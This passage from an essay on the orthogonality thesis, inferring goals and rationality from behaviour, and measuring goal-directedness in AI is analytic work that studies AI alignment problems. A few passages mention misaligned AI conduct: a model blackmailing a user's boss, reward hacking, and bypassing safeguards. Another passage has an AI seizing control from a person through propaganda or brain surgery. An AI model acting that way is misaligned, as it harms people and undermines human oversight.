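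Häggström replies that the program can entertain all of these thoughts without accepting them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program takes "better" to mean "leading to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same, and a program that is good at avoiding errors will not believe otherwise. By the same standard, the program should accept that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, because conflicting goals would make it win fewer games, yet Müller and Cannon list this as a thought it cannot have.

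Häggström applies the same argument for goal preservation to a machine that reflects on its final goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce, so it could think hard about its goal and still keep it.

Müller and Cannon could object that "better" doesn't mean "better for winning at Go". In reply, Häggström asks what it does mean. It might mean "with fewer violations of the Ten Commandments", or "with more pleasure and less suffering". The Go program could work out that killing everyone does badly by both standards without being motivated to follow either. To motivate it, we would need a standard that motivates any intelligent agent who understands it, and so the argument again depends on the three premises about moral truth. Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon assume moral realism throughout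 without stating it.

Some critics also suggest that defenders could rescue the thesis with relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, which would make reflecting on goals pointless. But the thesis doesn't need relativism, since a historian can consistently judge that a conqueror's aims were monstrous and his campaigns brilliant.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine which did so never had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal was to maximise them until it found something worthier. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that minds can have stable final goals, which is part of what his critics dispute. The answer also makes his claim hard to test, because if every change of goal reveals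 an earlier goal that allowed for the change, nothing an agent does could count as reflection changing its final goal.

The best evidence for Müller and Cannon is that people reflect on their goals and revise them. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what our final goals are, or whether we have any, which leads us to try out different lives until one suits us. He thinks the closest human approximation to a paperclip maximiser is an addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But if unclear goals leave people open to change, they might do the same to a machine, and nothing guarantees that an advanced AI will have one explicit goal. Häggström has shown how an agent could reflect without changing its mind, which is enough to defend the thesis as a claim about possibility but doesn't establish how often real machines would resemble that agent.

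### Changing a goal that others can see

Agents with explicit goals may still have reason to change them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops an exception that Bostrom had listed briefly, in which an agent alters its goals to influence others. In the paper's example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she plays Nice rather than Mean, but once she has played Nice, the AI gains nothing by giving it to her. Alice foresees this and plays Mean.

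We can put numbers on the example by supposing that the AI wants only paperclips. It can make 100 clips if Alice plays Nice and 40 if she plays Mean, and the reward would cost it 10 clips. It then considers rewriting its utility function so that a broken promise counts as a loss of 50 clips:

| What the AI values | Utility if it pays Alice | Utility if it doesn't | What Alice does | Clips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
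| Clips only | 90 | 100 | Plays Mean, expecting no reward | 40 |
| Clips, minus 50 for a broken promise | 90 | 50 | Plays Nice, expecting the reward | 90 |

The AI makes 50 more clips if it stops caring only about clips, so its original goal gives it a reason to change that goal.

Miller and colleagues name three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function if it adopts the new one, it must care how others treat it, and those others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. If Alice could not check the change, she would have no more reason to trust the AI than before. A good reputation might persuade her without any rewriting, but an agent that can alter itself has less reason to protect its reputation, because it could cheat one partner and then visibly change its utility function to win the trust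 of the next.

Häggström later gave a more extreme example, in which a stronger AI captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it gives up its goal. It would have refused if it had made itself hate giving in to blackmail before its capture, as the machine does in a story by Miller and colleagues. If the captor could have known this in advance, it might have had no reason to make the threat.

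Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The *strong* version holds that, in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The *weak* version holds that, for more or less any such pair, there is *some* environment in which the two are compatible. Alice's presence puts a highly intelligent agent at a disadvantage if it wants only paperclips, which counts against the strong version. The weak version survives because the same agent would have no reason to change its goal in a world without Alice, or in one where it was powerful enough to ignore her. Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies to an agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment.

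At the other extreme, they describe an environment so competitive that any agent that does slightly worse than its rivals dies out. Each agent gives up a little more of its original goal to make itself a better partner or a more credible enemy, until all the survivors want almost the same thing. A former paperclip maximiser might then give only a small percentage of its concern to paperclips.

Even the case against the strong version is partly about timing. Just before the AI in Alice's world rewrites itself, it wants only paperclips and is intelligent enough to see why it should change. That intelligence and that goal therefore do exist together, though only temporarily. They might last together if others couldn't read the AI's goals.

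### Goals that rest on a picture of the world

In all these examples, the machine knows exactly what a paperclip is. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a goal can stay fixed in this way while the agent's understanding grows. She disputes a different version of the thesis, also called the strong form, which appears in Arbital's article and is repeated in the LessWrong wiki. In this version, pursuing a goal intelligently involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, and there is no mention of environments.

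Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, holds that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same. Some parts of a mind, which she calls oblique, change with thought but don't all end up in the same place. She rejects both the view that goals are independent of intelligence and the view, which she calls diagonal, that all goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

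Her most concrete argument is about *ontology*, an agent's theory of what exists. We usually define a utility function over the things in some ontology, and a more intelligent agent will tend to replace its ontology with a more accurate one. Suppose a machine that knows only about wire, paper and offices learns the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It later learns atomic physics and finds that it can arrange 10,000 atoms in the shape of a clip. An ordinary clip weighs about a gram and contains roughly 10²² atoms, so the same metal would make about 10¹⁸ of the tiny ones. If these count as paperclips, making ordinary clips wastes nearly all the metal, but if a paperclip has to hold paper, the tiny ones are worthless. Both definitions fit everything the machine had met before, so its original goal doesn't determine which it should use.

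The machine could look for a translation from its new ontology to the old one and keep using its old utility function. This would be easy if new physics merely added detail to the old picture, but Taylor points out that it can also distort that picture, as relativity does the Newtonian one. Choosing the translation that distorts least would require a measure of distortion, and Taylor thinks that choosing that measure looks more like having a preference than following a rule of reason. She knows of no satisfactory solution. A reader replied that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence that none exists.

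If Taylor is right, greater intelligence can force an agent to change what it wants, or at least to settle something its goal left open. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to keep a goal through many scientific discoveries. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's thesis, because either reading of "paperclip" gives the machine a definite and very odd goal. Another reader argued more generally that any coherent utility function defined over an accurate picture of the world should still be available to an arbitrarily intelligent agent, by *some* path of learning. Taylor accepts that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, but she thinks that certain combinations of goal and intelligence are much more natural than others, and so more likely to arise.

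Taylor also argues from coherence. Nobody can calculate expected utilities exactly in a complicated world, so agents of low intelligence will be far from coherent, while highly intelligent ones may approach coherence to avoid exploitation. Intelligence would then affect the form of an agent's preferences. But a paperclip maximiser can satisfy the axioms of utility theory, so this argument does not limit which coherent goals an intelligent agent could have. It also relies on the money-pump arguments that Thornley criticised.

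Taylor's example of an oblique process is *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs. The algorithm can settle on any probability for a statement that nobody can prove or disprove, but its initial probabilities still change as the market gradually makes them consistent with one another. If we added symbols for how good various outcomes are, the algorithm would revise its probabilities for statements about those too. Taylor finds no separate set of values in it that further reasoning leaves unchanged. This is good evidence that some minds would lack such a set, though an engineer who wanted a fixed goal could try a different design.

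The discussion of *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* includes the claim that the orthogonality thesis is "stone-dead" because some goals don't fit into an overly simple model of the world. But Bostrom had already allowed this exception for simple minds.

### Competition between minds

The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) builds on Taylor's argument and the philosopher Nick Land's writings. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence does not make a mind humane, but denies that training, self-modification and competition would plausibly produce such a machine.

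The essay's main reason is that a narrow goal puts an agent at a continuing disadvantage. Each time the paperclip maximiser revises its physics, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip. It must also resist changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable. A rival that valued intelligence and power for their own sake would have neither burden and might win. *Orthogonality is expensive* also treats practical burdens as decisive, but for a different reason. It argues that full generality requires prohibitive resources, so a system that can serve any goal equally well is only one extreme on a range of possible designs.

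Defenders can answer that the paperclip maximiser has as much reason to win as its rival, since it will make no clips if it loses. It could store its definition of a paperclip, spend a million years gaining knowledge and power, and settle the details afterwards. According to the essay, a goal has to survive that million years of self-examination. But the essay doesn't estimate the resources needed to preserve the goal, and a small amount would matter only in a close contest.

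The essay takes more seriously the possibility that a machine with a foolish goal might gain complete control before any wiser rival appeared. It answers that keeping control forever would require ever more intelligence. This is probably true, but a machine can become more intelligent in order to make paperclips. A reader also questioned whether competition favours intelligence at all, given how well ants do. In a world where programs can copy themselves very easily, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few very clever ones.

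To its credit, the essay describes two results, either of which would change its author's mind about what is likely. One is that increasingly capable models keep their original training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. The other is that agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments.

### Values as a guide to what is relevant

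Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, comes closest to saying that intelligence cannot work without values. He argues that the two evolved together in living things. An animal's eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and pass over most of the background. A bitter taste is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food will make the animal ill.

Heylighen's central argument uses the *frame problem*, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could check them all, so an intelligent agent needs something to direct its attention to what is relevant, and he thinks values do this. A machine that cared only about paperclips and tried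 to list every obstacle to making them would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and endless other possibilities.

This is a good argument against a machine that checks every possibility, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't require one. An agent can narrow its search with rules of thumb that are not among its ends. A chess player counts a queen as worth about nine pawns because this helps her find good moves, but she will sacrifice the queen for checkmate. The program AlphaZero, which Müller and Cannon mention as an example of superhuman play, learned what to look for in a position by playing against itself, without absorbing anyone's wider values. Heylighen would answer that board games are closed worlds, and that rules of thumb from one domain often fail in another. That suggests a general paperclip maximiser would be hard to build, but not that it would have to value something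 other than clips to pay attention to termites.

Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, which answer questions by predicting how a text would plausibly continue. He argues that they escape the frame problem because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If we ask such a model to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly continue with a condemnation, because that is what people write. If we ask it to design a system that maximises paperclip production, Heylighen puts at zero the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material.

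At most, this describes what one method of training tends to produce, and Heylighen's own examples suggest that the tendency has limits. He notes that users can bypass a model's safeguards, and that a model trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He also discusses *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. Human writing includes both sermons and the speeches of villains, and a model can learn to continue either. Only experiments on trained models can show which values they act on.

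Heylighen also holds that a language model has no goals of its own and gets them from its users. If so, the same model can apply the same knowledge and reasoning to very different goals, such as planning a paperclip factory or a stamp factory, though it may refuse some requests. This is much closer to Bostrom's view than Heylighen's conclusion suggests.

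## Inferring ends and rationality from behaviour, 1973 onwards

In the arguments about paperclips, we stipulate what the machine wants. With an actual person or machine, we have to infer this from behaviour, which also depends on what the agent believes and how well it chooses. Philosophers took up this problem in the 1970s while asking how anyone could understand a stranger. AI researchers ran into it again when trying to build machines that learn what people want by watching what people do.

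### Interpreting a stranger

In 1973, the philosopher Donald Davidson used the term *radical interpretation* for the problem of understanding a speaker without already knowing his language or beliefs. Suppose an interpreter notices that a man says the same word whenever it rains. He may mean "rain" and believe, rightly, that it is raining, or he may mean "sunshine" and believe, wrongly, that the sun is out. She could work out his meaning from his beliefs or his beliefs from his meaning, but she starts with neither. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that she has to work out both together, and he compared her task with decision theory. She can begin only if she assumes that he is mostly right about things like the weather, an assumption philosophers call the *principle of charity*.

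In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) extended the problem from a person's words to everything he thinks and wants. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would react in other circumstances, and asked how those facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires. Lewis proposed six principles, and two matter most here. The *rationalization principle* is that we should attribute beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does, so that his action has the highest expected utility of those open to him. The principle of charity is that we should attribute the beliefs and desires that Karl ought to have, as far as we can judge.

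Suppose Karl raises his arm as a taxi approaches. He may want a ride and think that a raised arm stops taxis, or he may dread taxis and think that a raised arm drives them away. Both accounts give him a good reason to raise his arm, so the rationalization principle doesn't help us choose between them. We prefer the first because a man who has spent his life in a city should know what taxis do.

Charity allows Karl to be wrong. If someone has deceived him, Lewis would attribute to him the false belief we would have formed in his place. Lewis suggested that some shared way of learning from evidence and shared basic values should roughly account for both Karl's attitudes and ours, given our different lives. Training also changes people (Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example), so the match is only rough.

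Lewis thought that these principles are part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire". If so, we can't first discover what Karl wants and then check whether he is reasonable, because a creature that didn't roughly conform to the principles would have no desires to discover. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, emphasises how little rationality the principles demand. Lewis denied that having beliefs and desires requires ideal rationality, and wrote that in ordinary psychology we credit people with only "a modicum of rationality". We can therefore call Karl forgetful or a bad gambler, but we can't attribute an end to him while supposing that he is irrational in everything he does.

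Critics doubt that charity can do this. McGinn (1986) argued in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if interpretation had to be as charitable as Davidson thought, traditional doubts about whether the external world exists would not even arise, which he considered absurd. Lewis's version is less open to this objection because it allows a thoroughly deceived man to be thoroughly wrong. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* points out that three charitable interpreters with different evidence and desires would each interpret the same woman differently.

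The same paper argues that Davidson and Lewis relied on theorems that derive beliefs and desires from preferences. It also argues that no existing theorem is adequate, because each one leaves the correct interpretation undetermined, does not apply to ordinary people, or requires information the interpreter cannot have. Elliott replies that critics often misunderstand the role of such theorems in Lewis's theory.

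Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. For example, there may be no single right account of what a compulsive thief wants, because no account fits him well. But if someone proved that two different accounts of Karl could both satisfy every principle perfectly, Lewis would have concluded that we had not yet found all the principles.

### Perverse interpretations and natural ends

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, proved that if we require only that beliefs and desires make sense of behaviour, we can always find a perverse account of them that fits as well as a reasonable one. He described a person by two functions. C gives the probability she assigns to each possible world before any evidence, and V gives the value she places on it. C and V fit her if, whatever evidence she received, she would take an action with the highest expected value given that evidence.

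Lewis called two worlds equivalent for an agent if she has the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. If we swap the probabilities that C assigns to equivalent worlds, and also swap the values that V assigns to them, C and V fit her exactly as well as before.

Suppose a woman sends money to a distant hospital and never hears what happened to it. She has read the hospital's brochure. On the natural account, she is 90% confident that the money will buy medicine, which she values at 10, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will buy poison, which she values at −10. The donation is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 to her. A second account swaps both the probabilities and the values, so that she is 90% confident that the money will buy poison, which she values at 10, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will buy medicine, which she values at −10. The donation is still worth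 8 to her.

We might test her by showing her a newspaper report that the hospital's staff are poisoners. She keeps her money. On the natural account, she doesn't want people poisoned and is now 90% confident that they would be. On the perverse account, she doesn't want people to get medicine and treats the report as evidence that they would. Both accounts put the value of a donation at −8, so the test doesn't distinguish them. We could ask her what she believes, but her answer would be more behaviour for us to interpret.

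Charity rules out the perverse account because nobody should learn from brochures and newspapers in that way. But Lewis thought that charity also has to favour some ends over others, and he explained how using the idea of a *natural* property, one that makes the things that share it objectively alike. For example, we attribute to people a desire for a long life, rather than a desire for a long life if they weren't born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were. A woman born on a Thursday might do exactly the same things whichever of the two she wanted.

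Lewis compared this with Saul Kripke's puzzle about arithmetic. *Quaddition* gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but the answer is 5 if any of the numbers is above some limit. If a pupil has never met a number above the limit, her answers fit both addition and quaddition. Lewis's solution was that, by default, the pupil intends to add. She could intend to quadd, for example if she told herself that it would be fun to tease philosophers by quadding from tomorrow, but we would need some positive sign of it.

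On Lewis's view, a person can have a bizarre end, but we need better evidence to attribute it than to attribute an ordinary one. If Parfit's hedonist has an agonising operation on a Tuesday because the hospital offered him no other day, we shouldn't conclude that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. If he repeatedly pays extra to move operations to Tuesdays, and we can find no false belief to explain this, we can attribute the indifference to him.

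This presumption is against gerrymandered ends. Counting blades of grass and making paperclips are pointless but simple ends, so it doesn't count against them. The presumption also gives less reassurance about machines than it might seem to, because Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows how the subject would behave in every circumstance. If a machine would behave differently on Mondays, that interpreter has positive evidence of an odd end, even if nobody has yet watched the machine on a Monday.

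*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that natural properties matter to Lewis's theory of meaning only because they matter to his theory of rationality. If so, we already use a standard for reasonable ends when we decide which ends someone has, before anyone criticises those ends. Broome reached a similar conclusion about how to describe Maurice's holidays. A Humean can answer that a rule for attributing ends is not a rule for judging them. Once we have enough evidence that a man is indifferent to future Tuesdays, we have overcome Lewis's presumption that people's ends are reasonable, and the presumption gives us no further reason to call him irrational.

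### Planners, rewards and policies

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a related result about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine tries to infer what people want from what they do. They used three definitions:

- A *reward function* R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1.
- A *policy* π determines which action the person takes in each state.
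- A *planner* p is a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and so holds all of the person's rationality and bias.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every reward function and every policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function we give it. Observing what someone does therefore rules out no reward function unless we assume something about the planner.

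Suppose a man passes a biscuit tin twice a day. In the morning he leaves the biscuits alone, and in the evening he eats one. The table gives four accounts of his behaviour. Its four columns of numbers are the rewards for leaving or eating a biscuit at each time.

| What he wants | Morning: leave | Morning: eat | Evening: leave | Evening: eat | How he chooses | Mistakes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
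| Exactly what he does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the highest reward | 0 |
| The opposite of what he does | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lowest reward | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed routine | 0 |
| To eat no biscuits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward in the morning and the lowest in the evening | 1 |

All four accounts predict the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the dieter's behaviour whether he makes no mistakes, one or two each day. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three accounts *degenerate*, and we can construct them for any policy. The first is built the same way as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. Most people would find the fourth the most natural, since it describes a dieter who is weak in the evenings.

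The difference matters to anyone who wants to help him. We should lock the tin in the evening if he is a dieter and leave it open if he wants exactly what he does. If he wants the opposite of what he does, we should encourage him to eat a biscuit in the morning and lock the tin in the evening. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the outcome falls short of the best possible by at least half as much as the worst mistake could. For example, suppose locking the tin is worth either 1 or −1 to the man, we don't know which, and leaving it open has the opposite value. The wrong choice leaves him 2 worse off than the right one, and tossing a coin leaves him 1 worse off on average.

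### Why more evidence and simpler explanations do not settle it

We cannot solve the problem by watching the man for longer, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows his whole policy and so can predict everything he will do. New situations help only if we know something about how he chooses. If we knew that he always took the best option, we could learn a lot by changing the biscuits or charging him for them. Without any such assumption, we can extend each degenerate account to cover every new choice.

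We might instead prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. We can turn a program for a compatible pair into a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the policy, because we can build each pair from the policy with a few extra instructions.

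Suppose the shortest program for a man's whole policy is a million bits long. Suppose a degenerate pair takes 100 bits more than that program, and a reasonable pair takes 1,000 bits more than the program because it must specify which of his actions are mistakes. Under a common rule that favours simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so the degenerate pair is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the reasonable one.

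Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that reasonable accounts are more complex. They point out how much detail such an account would need. In one experiment, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, both within and between cultures, which suggests that the right account does not simply follow from the behaviour.

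The conjecture could be wrong. If the man's brain does assign values to biscuits and then plan, the shortest program for his policy may already contain those values, and the dieter's account may be as simple as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it. Any account also has a reversed version that is almost as simple, made by changing the sign of every reward and having the planner treat each reward as if it had the opposite sign. The reverse of our dieter is a man who always wants a biscuit, denies himself one in the morning, and gets what he wants in the evening. Both men make one mistake a day, and the second is almost as believable as the first.

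Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The simplest reward function is that of a man who wants nothing, and the simplest planner takes the highest or the lowest reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the standard degenerate pairs, but not a combination that uses one of them in the morning and another in the evening. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem either.

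The argument depends on the programming language, since a description that is short in one language may be long in another. We could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the dieter's account and every other account is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their result to languages in which a few basic operations are short, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest of several numbers. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but no definition of a reasonable language is agreed on. Someone who chose a language because it made the dieter's account short would already be assuming that this account was better.

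### Bringing in assumptions from outside

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational behaviour, and that we cannot derive these from observation alone. They compare this with Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share some such assumptions. Lewis's principle of charity would be one example. Lewis thought such principles help define what it is to want something, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann do not need to take a view on that. They only call an account reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality.

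The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that people choose well but with some random error. If Q(a) is the value of taking action *a*, the probability of taking it is proportional to

exp(βQ(a))

where a higher β means fewer errors. Suppose the man eats a biscuit on seven evenings out of ten. Since ln(0.7/0.3) is about 0.85, the model implies that eating is worth 0.85/β more to him than not eating. A dieter who gives in on seven evenings out of ten would produce the same figure, and the model would count his most frequent mistake as his preference. Random error is a poor description of mistakes that people make regularly.

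Owain Evans and colleagues therefore tried to infer particular biases and preferences together. One of these biases was *hyperbolic discounting*, in which people give extra weight to immediate rewards, so their preferences can reverse as a temptation gets closer. Suppose that every morning the man puts the tin in a box that won't open until the next day. If we assume that he either chooses consistently or has this bias, the box is good evidence that he is a dieter with the bias. But if we allow any planner, his behaviour could also be explained by a liking for locking things in boxes.

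Other researchers have tried to learn the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising attempt, which starts with a planner close to the random-error model and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes. This requires less knowledge of human biases than listing them in advance, but it still starts by assuming that people are nearly rational.

Another idea is to treat apparent biases as the best use of limited time and mental effort in the environment where humans evolved. This could give us a principled theory of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this theory would be extremely hard to work out in practice, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly are not.

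Any workable method has to assume something about rationality, so we need to know how much harm a wrong assumption does. Suppose a man is indifferent between one biscuit now and two pieces of fruit tomorrow. If we assume that he cares equally about today and tomorrow, we infer that he likes a biscuit twice as much as a piece of fruit. But if he gives tomorrow half as much weight as today, he likes a biscuit and a piece of fruit equally. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied such errors mathematically and concluded that even a slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to a very wrong reward function.

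We might also look for evidence inside the person. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. He can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice matches his bet, which is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. If she wants his money, she has probably judged from the cards that he is bluffing or mistaken. If she wants to seduce him by letting him win, she has probably judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

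We might be able to tell which account is right from how she reached her decision, though not from the decision itself. On the first account, she works out her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if that chance is above 50%. On the second, she works it out from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if that chance is below 50%. If we could read these steps in a computer program, we would know what she wanted, provided we knew that a variable with a name like "probability of winning" stood for that probability. In a human brain, we would have to find the variables as well as work out what they meant, so we would again be interpreting, though with much more evidence.

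Even correctly separating a person's ends from his mistakes could be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that serves someone's reward function and can detect that he pursues it badly has a reason to take control from him. It could lock the biscuit tin permanently, or change his mind with propaganda or brain surgery.

### "True" preferences in economics

Economists face a milder version of this choice when they advise governments. They have traditionally measured how well off people are by how far their preferences are satisfied, which is difficult if the preferences people reveal depend on irrelevant details. Many behavioural economists treat these inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen without them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach, which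 they call *preference purification*, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Other students first received the mug and then decided whether to sell it back for the same sums. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those choosing and $7.12 for those selling. A plausible explanation is that people notice a loss more than an equal gain, but this does not show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers too little.

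The poisoner's conflicting answers about gambles raised the same problem, and so do two choices that the economist Maurice Allais described:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2.5 million, otherwise nothing |

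Many people take the first option in choice 1 and the second in choice 2. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 × U($500,000) is greater than 0.1 × U($2.5 million), and the second implies the reverse. Savage, whose axioms rule this pattern out, gave these same answers when he first saw the problem. He still found both preferences attractive but decided he could not keep both. His theory required him to change one of them but did not determine which.

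Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are clearer. Households often fail to choose the cheapest supplier of identical energy, and we can reasonably call this a mistake because we can assume that they would rather pay less. Here we know the end independently of the choice. There is no objective ranking like price for a coffee mug, or for a choice between an apple and a chocolate bar.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, two leading supporters of purification, wanted to steer people towards choices that would make them better off by their own judgement. They called a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. According to Infante and colleagues, this assumes that each person contains an *inner rational agent* with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.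 In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the inner agent supplies the reward function and the shell makes the planner go wrong.

To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit at a cafeteria, whichever is nearer the front. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits of attention, information, cognitive ability or self-control. SuperReasoner knows how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that neither is better overall. If he then follows his inclination to take whichever is at the front, he has made no error of reasoning.

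Thornley rejected the completeness axiom, which requires a rational person to have a preference between every two options. Even if we accept the axiom, SuperReasoner might have to invent a preference between cake and fruit to satisfy it. Infante and colleagues argue that we would have no good reason to say that Joe had this preference all along. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that we cannot recover a person's reward function from behaviour alone, even if he has one. Infante and colleagues' objection goes further, because Joe may have no consistent preference between cake and fruit for us to recover.

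Hausman holds that sound reasoning need not produce a complete set of preferences, and in *'On the Econ within'*, a reply to him, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification differently, arguing that we can understand purified preferences in terms of structural rationality, or coherence, without supposing that a rational agent inside each person is reasoning correctly. This avoids the doubtful psychological assumption, but we must still choose among consistent sets of preferences. A student who valued the mug at $3.12 whether buying or selling would be consistent, and so would one who valued it at $7.12 in both cases. We need some reason other than consistency to decide which price is closer to what the students really wanted.

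## Measuring competence and values in trained AI systems, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can restart a trained AI system, change one detail and compare the results, whereas an economist who repeats an offer to a person cannot expect a fresh answer each time. But to infer the system's values, researchers still have to assume something about its rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

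Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, define a goal as a representation that affects behaviour "via a principle of rationality". They contrast goals with habits. If an experimenter moves the water in a maze and the rat soon stops running to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence that the rat had a goal rather than just a habit. Since 2024, AI researchers have proposed several ways to measure how far a system pursues a goal, and each assumes something different about how a system with a goal would behave.

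### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The paper's measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions of that behaviour. One assumes that the system pursues a given utility function with some level of competence, and the other assumes that it acts at random. The more accurate the first prediction is relative to the second, the more goal-directed the system is.

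In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Suppose that getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it −1. MEG predicts the mouse's moves with the random-error model from inverse reinforcement learning, in which the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × utility). This is the most random prediction that still gives the mouse a certain average utility, so it adds as few other assumptions as possible. To match the mouse, we need

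exp(β) / [exp(β) + exp(−β)] = 0.8

which makes β equal to ln 2, or about 0.69. We then average the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each move the mouse made, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random prediction scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. We can do the same for other mice:

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG |
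|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | Minus infinite | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because cheese predicts the behaviour of both equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give the avoider a negative score instead. That would label it bad at getting cheese, when it may be very good at avoiding it.

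The score does not depend on the units of utility. If we double every utility, the best-fitting β halves and the prediction stays the same. If we instead fixed β at 1, the model would give each move of a mouse that always finds the cheese a probability of 0.88 with the original utilities and 0.98 with the doubled ones, although both utility functions express the same preferences.

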